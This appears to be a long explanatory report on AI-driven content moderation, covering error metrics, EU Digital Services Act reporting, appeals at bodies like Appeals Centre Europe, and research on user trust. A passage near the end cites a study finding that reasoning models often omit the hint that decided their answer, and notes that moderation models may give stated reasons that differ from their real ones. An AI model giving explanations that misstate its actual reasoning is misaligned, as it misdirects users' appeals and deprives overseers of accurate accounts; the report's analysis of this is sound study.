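- Which languages did they cover? Employees complained particularly about posts in languages other than English, and a good average could hide such a problem.
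- Who judged the answers? Meta says it compares its systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers' verdicts were the ground truth, no system could score better than they did, so the "humans" in the 13% claim would have to be other reviewers.
- Is the figure per decision or in total? The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) points out that AI can make mistakes faster and in larger numbers than people. If reviewers get 10% of a million decisions wrong, they make 100,000 mistakes. A system that gets 8.7% wrong but makes two million decisions makes 174,000.

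Meta's claim that it halved its mistakes in the United States by early 2025 is hard to interpret because the company was also removing much less and didn't explain how it had calculated the drop. Facebook's spam removals alone fell from 730 million to 366 million over the same period, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

Meta's new systems may well be better than its reviewers. Meta could make that much easier to judge by publishing four numbers for both in each category and language: correct removals, wrongful removals, missed violations and permitted posts correctly left up.

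### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish reports on their moderation. Under Article 15, reports on automated systems must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", as worded in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report these indicators separately for each official EU language.

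The law doesn't define accuracy. The usual definition is the share of all verdicts that are right, which isn't very useful when violations are rare. If 0.1% of posts break the policy, a system that never removes anything is 99.9% accurate. Davy considers the figures platforms had published under this article essentially meaningless. He also notes that the data the Act requires closely resembles what companies were already publishing voluntarily when the European Commission, the EU's executive, consulted them in 2020.

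The Commission has since asked for more. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates, which ask for precision and recall as well as accuracy. The first reports in this format cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared those of the eight largest social media platforms:

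| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook's automated systems miss about half of violations, yet their accuracy rounds to 100%. If YouTube's three figures for users' content all describe the same set of items, its systems correctly flagged about 16 violations per million items and missed about 10,800. But YouTube may be counting something else, such as violations that other parts of its moderation caught.

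Some of the figures can't describe a single set of decisions. Snapchat reported 95% recall, 94% precision and 84% accuracy. If there were 1,000 violations, 95% recall would mean the system caught 950 and missed 50, and 94% precision would mean it also wrongly flagged about 61 other items. That makes 111 errors among at least 1,061 items, so accuracy should be at least 89%. Snapchat's overall figures may be averages of results from different countries or categories.

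The same calculation gives TikTok a minimum accuracy of 91.7%, almost exactly what it reported. The reported figure would therefore include hardly any permitted posts that the system correctly left up. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, but a difference in definition might explain the higher figure, so the apparent drop of more than seven points is weak evidence that its moderation got worse.

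The breakdown by language is incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, LinkedIn 22 and X only 7. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. (The same paper by Trujillo and colleagues also lists LinkedIn among the platforms that reported by country.) Belgium, for example, has three official languages, so its national average can't show which of them a system handles badly.

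Other numbers in the reports also call for caution. YouTube's figures imply 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

### The database of moderation decisions

The DSA also requires platforms to give users a "clear and specific" explanation of each restriction, called a statement of reasons, and to send an anonymised copy to a public database (*Automated Transparency*, 2024). The eight platforms submitted about 630 million statements for the second half of 2025.

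*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) and other early studies of the database found serious problems with its data. Platforms often chose broad categories, left optional fields empty and cited their terms of service without naming the rule. X, Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports, but their database records didn't show it.

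Many of these problems remain. The table compares the number of actions that platforms said they took on their own initiative under their terms of service. The two sources should agree:

| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
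| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube (users' content) | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Snapchat's discrepancy was reversed for actions that followed users' reports of illegal content, with 1.76 million in the database and 2,961 in its own report. TikTok and X also submitted records late, with median delays of 18 and 31 days, although the law requires platforms to submit them "without undue delay". X labelled nearly all its decisions as not automated, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X made almost all of them on the day the content appeared.

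The common format allows easy comparison of the volume of decisions across platforms, as the European Commission says, but the data are not yet consistent enough for it. Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest have reasonably consistent data on actions they took on their own initiative. For several other platforms, outsiders can't tell how many decisions were made or how many of those were made by software, so any error rate would be uncertain.

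Even complete records would not show how many decisions were wrong, because they leave out the posts. A researcher can learn that TikTok removed a video for harassment, but can't watch the video to judge whether it was harassment.

Independent audits could fill part of this gap. Zornetta (2026) considers the audits required by Article 37 one of the DSA's most significant innovations, because platforms' disclosures have long been impossible to verify. An auditor with access to the underlying posts could draw random samples of removed posts and posts left up, have independent reviewers label them, and compare the results with the precision and recall the platform reports.

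## Appeals, explanations and user trust

A baker selling gluten-free brownies posts, "Two trays of special brownies left, message me to collect." The platform's model interprets "special" as a reference to cannabis and removes the post as an attempt to sell drugs. An audit might count this removal among thousands of others, but the baker has to appeal to get the post restored.

### What an appeal has to do

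When a platform removes a baker's post about "special brownies", the baker needs to know why before appealing. If the notice only says "Your post doesn't follow our rules", the baker could think that the platform objects to home-made food. With a notice such as "We think 'special brownies' refers to drugs", the baker knows what to address in the appeal.

The baker also needs somewhere to explain that the brownies are gluten-free, because even a very careful judge can't tell that from the post. A text box and a link to the bakery's page would probably be enough. A drug dealer could make the same claim, so whoever decides the appeal has to check it, for instance against the account's older posts.

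Rechecking a post with the same model and prompt achieves very little, because a model that misreads "special brownies" once will usually misread it again. When Liu and colleagues ran a small model six times, it gave the same verdict every time on about 91% of examples.

Suppose 1,000 users appeal, and the platform was wrong to remove 300 of their posts. Suppose also that the model always repeats its verdict on 90% of posts and in effect tosses a coin on the rest. The table compares a second pass by this model with a separate reviewer who is right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's:

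| Second judge | Permitted posts restored (of 300) | Violations restored (of 700) | Wrong outcomes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Same model, same input | 15 | 35 | 320 |
| Separate reviewer | 270 | 70 | 100 |

The second pass corrects 5% of the wrongful removals. It also restores 35 violations by chance, so the platform ends up with more wrong outcomes than before the appeals.

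The separate reviewer does well mainly because its mistakes are assumed to be unrelated to the model's. A person who reads the model's decision first, or who learned the drugs rule from the same misleading examples, will repeat some of its errors. So will a second model trained on the first one's decisions. But the same model might well change its decision if it were also given the bakery's page.

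Finally, the platform has to use the result of the appeal beyond this one post. If it only restores the post, the model may remove the baker's next brownie post too, and other bakers' posts will stay down. The platform could search for recent removals with similar wording and add the case to its test set.

### Jasmine Ault's accounts

On September 24, 2026, Meta shut down three accounts belonging to Jasmine Ault of Toronto: a 20-year-old Facebook account, an Instagram account from 2011 and another for her dog. She could reach only chatbots, which didn't solve the problem, according to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won’t let her talk to a human* (2026).

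SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) relays more details from CBC News. Ault stayed up for about 26 hours trying to appeal. Within minutes of pressing the appeal button, she learned that her case was closed and that she couldn't appeal again. Meta said only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". She then paid US$14.99 for Meta Verified, a subscription she believed included human support. Instead, she got another chatbot, which closed her ticket because she had "reached her limit of support interactions".

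Ault suspects that someone tried to hack her. She found a record of suspicious login attempts, and Meta's records linked her phone number to someone in India. If she is right, the evidence that would clear her is in the login data rather than her posts. But she never learned which rule her Facebook account had supposedly broken, so she couldn't tell whether that evidence mattered.

In March 2026, Meta wrote that people would "continue to play a key role" in its most critical decisions, and gave appeals against disabled accounts as an example. That could mean a person decides every such appeal, or only that people design the system and check some of its decisions. If an appeal closes within minutes, a reviewer can have looked at it only briefly, if at all. Meta hasn't said who or what closed the case, or what kind of system disabled the accounts.

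Camille Hanson, mentioned earlier, waited a week for a refusal that ruled out further review, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026). In June 2025 Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, lost a business account she had built over nine years after she posted a video of herself with her daughter. Meta classed the case as child sexual exploitation and rejected her appeal, then restored the account and apologised after ABC News contacted the company, according to SmarterArticles. A journalist's inquiry works as an appeal because someone else then reviews the case, but few users can get a journalist to inquire.

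In a June decision about a disabled Instagram account, the Oversight Board (2026) recommended that companies let users give written reasons for an appeal and prioritise human review in edge cases. The case drew more than 750 public comments. Board member Michael McConnell wrote that users often can't appeal, or find the mechanisms "opaque, impractical or unavailable", as quoted in Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026).

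### Appeal rights in the European Union

If Ault lived in the EU, the Digital Services Act would give her three relevant rights.

Article 17 requires platforms to give users the statement of reasons described earlier. The platform has to say what it did, which facts and which rule it relied on, whether it used automated means, and how the user can challenge the decision. A platform that told a user only that a post "doesn't follow our rules" would not meet this standard.

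Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to run a free internal complaint system and to accept complaints for at least six months after a decision. People who reported a post can also use the system if the platform left the post up. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". This wording allows very little human involvement. A reviewer who approves 300 of a model's recommendations an hour spends 12 seconds on each, which is hardly enough time to open the page of the account concerned.

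Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Eleven such bodies now exist, according to Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*. All are currently free for users, and the platform pays the fees no matter who wins. Sullivan and colleagues argue that a fee structure meant to raise quality now rewards handling more cases instead. Their concern is plausible, since a body paid per case has a reason to take many and decide them quickly, but they also call for empirical study.

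The smallest companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21 of the Digital Services Act. The European Commission can itself enforce the Act against the very largest platforms. Reddit joined that group in August 2026, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

These legal rights haven't guaranteed a usable appeal. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. On November 30, 2026, it made Meta's commitments on complaints and the reporting of illegal content legally binding, and Meta has four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*). People will be able to reach the reporting tool within two clicks, down from 11 to 20 (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*,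 2026). Four days after making the commitments binding, the Commission asked the public for evidence on how the Act is working, including its complaint systems and outside dispute bodies (The Brussels Times, *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*, 2026).

### What happens to disputes at Appeals Centre Europe

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of the eleven bodies. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Pinterest and YouTube. When it accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the content and decides whether the platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. If the platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the Centre may make a "default decision" in the user's favour without seeing it.

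Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives a detailed breakdown for April 2025 to March 2026. Of about 10,300 decisions, 72% were default decisions. In the other 2,900 or so, the Centre reviewed the content and overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time:

| What the user challenged | Decisions after review | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
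| The platform left content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Users won 88% of the time if default decisions count as wins, but that figure overstates how much the system helps them. The Centre's decisions aren't binding, so a platform that ignores a request for content can also ignore the default decision that follows. Most users who disputed a suspension got only a default decision, because the Centre could review fewer than 3% of the more than 5,000 eligible disputes it received about suspensions. It also doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts, so it might have turned Ault away even if she lived in Dublin.

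A newer report covers October 2025 to September 2026, overlapping the first by six months. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports 43,000 disputes for that year and a 74% overturn rate where the Centre could review the content. The Centre initially assessed more than 19,600 disputes as eligible and reviewed content in nearly 5,000 decisions, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). Google supplied two of the more than 850 items the Centre requested.

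Scams became the largest category of cases, but they explain only a small part of the rise in the overturn rate from 59% to 74%. The Centre found violations in 86% of just over 1,000 cases about scam content that platforms had left up. Without those cases, the rate would still be about 71%. Platforms may have become less accurate, or users and campaign groups may have become better at choosing cases.

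The overturn rate can't show how often platforms are wrong overall, for the reasons given earlier, and the cases here are especially unrepresentative. In the earlier period, three organisations that work against hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the cases the Centre reviewed. They were looking for violations that platforms had missed, and the Centre agreed with them 68% of the time. The report also doesn't separate decisions by language models from those by older software or people.

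Those cases show that a successful appeal may achieve little. The Centre knew of only "a handful" in which the platform had carried out its decision. After a Champions League match in March 2026, it reviewed 20 racist comments on Instagram and found that all 20 broke Meta's rules, but several stayed online. But Meta did restore a Czech photographer's artistic nude in March 2026, after the photographer complained in December 2025. Facebook had removed the picture although the nipples were blurred, as its rules require.

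The Centre's decisions took 65 days on average. It has since cut that average by two weeks, but the process is still too slow for posts about events the following weekend.

### Whether users accept the decision

Users may also remain unconvinced after an appeal. Studies of what makes people accept a moderation decision have mostly used older tools or hypothetical scenarios.

In *When AI Moderates Online Content* (2022), Molina and Sundar told 676 people that AI, humans or both had judged posts for hate speech or suicidal thoughts. Some could also suggest changes to the criteria. On average, participants trusted AI as much as humans, and being able to suggest changes raised trust by giving them a sense of control.

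In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues showed US Facebook users a series of moderation decisions, each randomly attributed to paid contractors, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Participants saw expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries. But perceived legitimacy depended more on whether participants agreed with the decision than on who had made it.

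*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports an online experiment that offered people different ways to contest an automated decision. None of them made the decision seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal at all, or gave participants a greater feeling of control. Many participants used their appeals to object to automation or to moderation itself. An appeal can still be worth having if it corrects mistakes, but a platform shouldn't expect a new form of appeal to improve how users see its decisions.

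The evidence for explanations is more encouraging. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2024) used 85.5 million posts from two large subreddits to compare users who had seen explanations of why other people's posts were removed with similar users who hadn't. The users who had seen explanations went on to post more.

Explanations may also help people follow the rules. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. However, moderators may have chosen to explain their decisions to users who seemed likely to improve, and a study of past behaviour can't fully rule this out.

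*Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users within hours of a removal. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand the reason for it. Users who received an explanation were more likely to call the removal fair and say they would post again.

The clearest causal evidence concerns rules that people see before they post. In an experiment across 2,190 discussions on r/science, Matias (2019) added announcements of the rules at random. With the announcements, newcomers' comments were about eight percentage points more likely to follow the rules, and the number of newcomers taking part rose by 70% on average. Telling users in advance how to follow the rules might therefore help more than a good explanation afterwards. None of these studies tested an explanation that a language model had written about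 the user's own post.

### When the stated reason isn't the real one

Language models can write such explanations cheaply, which may be their most obvious contribution to appeals. But a convincing explanation can be wrong about why the model reached its verdict. As described earlier, models may cite standards that aren't in the policy, and training can teach them to write justifications for a label.

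*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models on questions that included hints about the answer and examined cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. These were exam-style questions and the models are now old, so the percentages don't apply to moderation in late 2026. But the results show that a model's explanation can omit something that decided its answer.

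A removal notice that gives the wrong reason can misdirect a user's appeal or their attempt to fix the post. Suppose a model removes a baker's post because it includes "message me to collect", a phrase common in drug advertisements, but the notice cites the word "special". The baker deletes "special" and posts again, and the model removes the second post too.

A platform can test a model's stated reason for flagging a post by changing the relevant feature and running the model again. If the stated reason is the word "special" and the model still flags the post without it, that word can't be the whole explanation. Running this test on every removal would at least double the work, so it makes more sense for appeals. The removal notice should also separate the rule the platform is applying, which a reviewer can confirm, from the model's account of its own reasoning.

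### How both kinds of error drive people away

A wrongful account ban silences someone directly. Ault, who works in marketing and communications, lost the portfolio she showed to prospective clients and couldn't tell friends that she hadn't blocked them. It is less clear how much removing a single post discourages people from writing another.

The largest study of this question, *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023), suggests that deleting a comment has a fairly short effect on how much its author comments. The study examined 412 million Facebook comments, comparing those that scored just above the threshold for automatic deletion with those just below it. In threads of up to 20 comments, deletion reduced later rule-breaking, including by other people. It also affected the commenter's own rule-breaking for longer than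 it affected how much they commented.

Some of these borderline comments were probably permitted, but the study doesn't report separately on people whose comments Facebook wrongly deleted. Those people may react worse than people who know they broke a rule. The study also looked at conventional classifiers and at deleted comments, which are a much smaller loss than deleted accounts.

Abuse drives people away too. In the Pew Research Center's *Online Harassment 2017*, a survey of 4,248 US adults, 27% said they had decided not to post something after seeing others harassed, and 13% said they had stopped using a service. These figures are self-reported, not measured changes in behaviour, but they include bystanders, whose decisions not to post don't appear in any count of removals or appeals.

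A platform may not notice this loss in its overall figures. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts at random from users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People who saw less toxicity spent less time on the platforms, but also posted less toxic content. Abuse can therefore hold many users' attention while driving its targets away. A company that judges its moderation by time spent may conclude that it is removing too much.

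The Oversight Board's June decision concerned an account that Meta had permanently disabled. The posts that Meta referred to the Board included visual threats, and the Board said the case illustrated the disproportionate abuse of women in public life and its connection to physical violence. It asked for due process for people who lose their accounts and protection for the people they target, two aims that can conflict. If a platform restores every suspended account while an appeal is pending, some users will face threats for longer, but if it restores none, people like Archer lose their income while they wait. One compromise is to keep the account's posts hidden but let the owner download data and contact customers, unless the account itself is being used to threaten someone.

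### Easy cases and hard cases

In *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024; journal version 2025), Tao Huang proposes treating different cases differently and argues that research on language models pays too much attention to accuracy. A platform has power over people's speech without authority from a constitution or an election, so its decisions need legitimacy, meaning that people have good grounds to accept them.

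Huang thinks platforms should handle easy cases, which have a clear answer, accurately, quickly and transparently. If someone posts the same fake investment link 500 times, the platform should delete it quickly and say which rule it broke. Hard cases involve complicated facts or conflicts between values on which reasonable people differ. There may be no agreed right answer, so the platform should give good reasons and let users take part in the process, somewhat as a court does.

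Huang argues that language models are most useful for separating hard cases from easy ones, explaining decisions, finding context for human reviewers and helping users make their case. Huang sees less value in their accuracy, because the models are slow and expensive for easy cases and accuracy is less meaningful in hard ones. The objection about speed and expense has weakened since 2024, as small models have become much cheaper to run.

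The proposal fits some of the evidence well. On Reddit comments that divided human moderators, models did about as well as chance, and better accuracy would be hard to define where moderators disagree. The experiments on trust support the proposal less. Participants in Pan and colleagues' study cared more about the outcome than the process, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no benefit from any appeal design they tried. A good procedure may make a decision more legitimate in principle without making the losing side feel better about it.

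The practical objection to participation is that it is slow and costly. Suppose a platform removes a million posts a day and 2% are hard cases. If three people each spend 20 minutes on every hard case, the reviews take 20,000 hours a day, which requires 2,500 people working eight-hour shifts. That doesn't include time to hear from the user, translate the post or handle repeat appeals.

A platform can also sort cases wrongly. If a model assigns a 99% probability that the brownie post is about drugs, the platform would treat the case as easy and delete the post quickly without asking the baker anything. An appeal could correct the sorting as well as the verdict if the case moved to a person whenever the user supplied a relevant fact missing from the first review. This would cost much less than giving every hard case a hearing, although it would miss people who don't appeal.

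A platform could also reserve the full procedure for a sample of posts. A panel of users and experts might discuss 100 difficult posts a month and publish its reasons, which the platform could then add to the library of past cases its model uses. The baker would probably never appear before this panel, but would still benefit if one of the 100 posts was about brownies.
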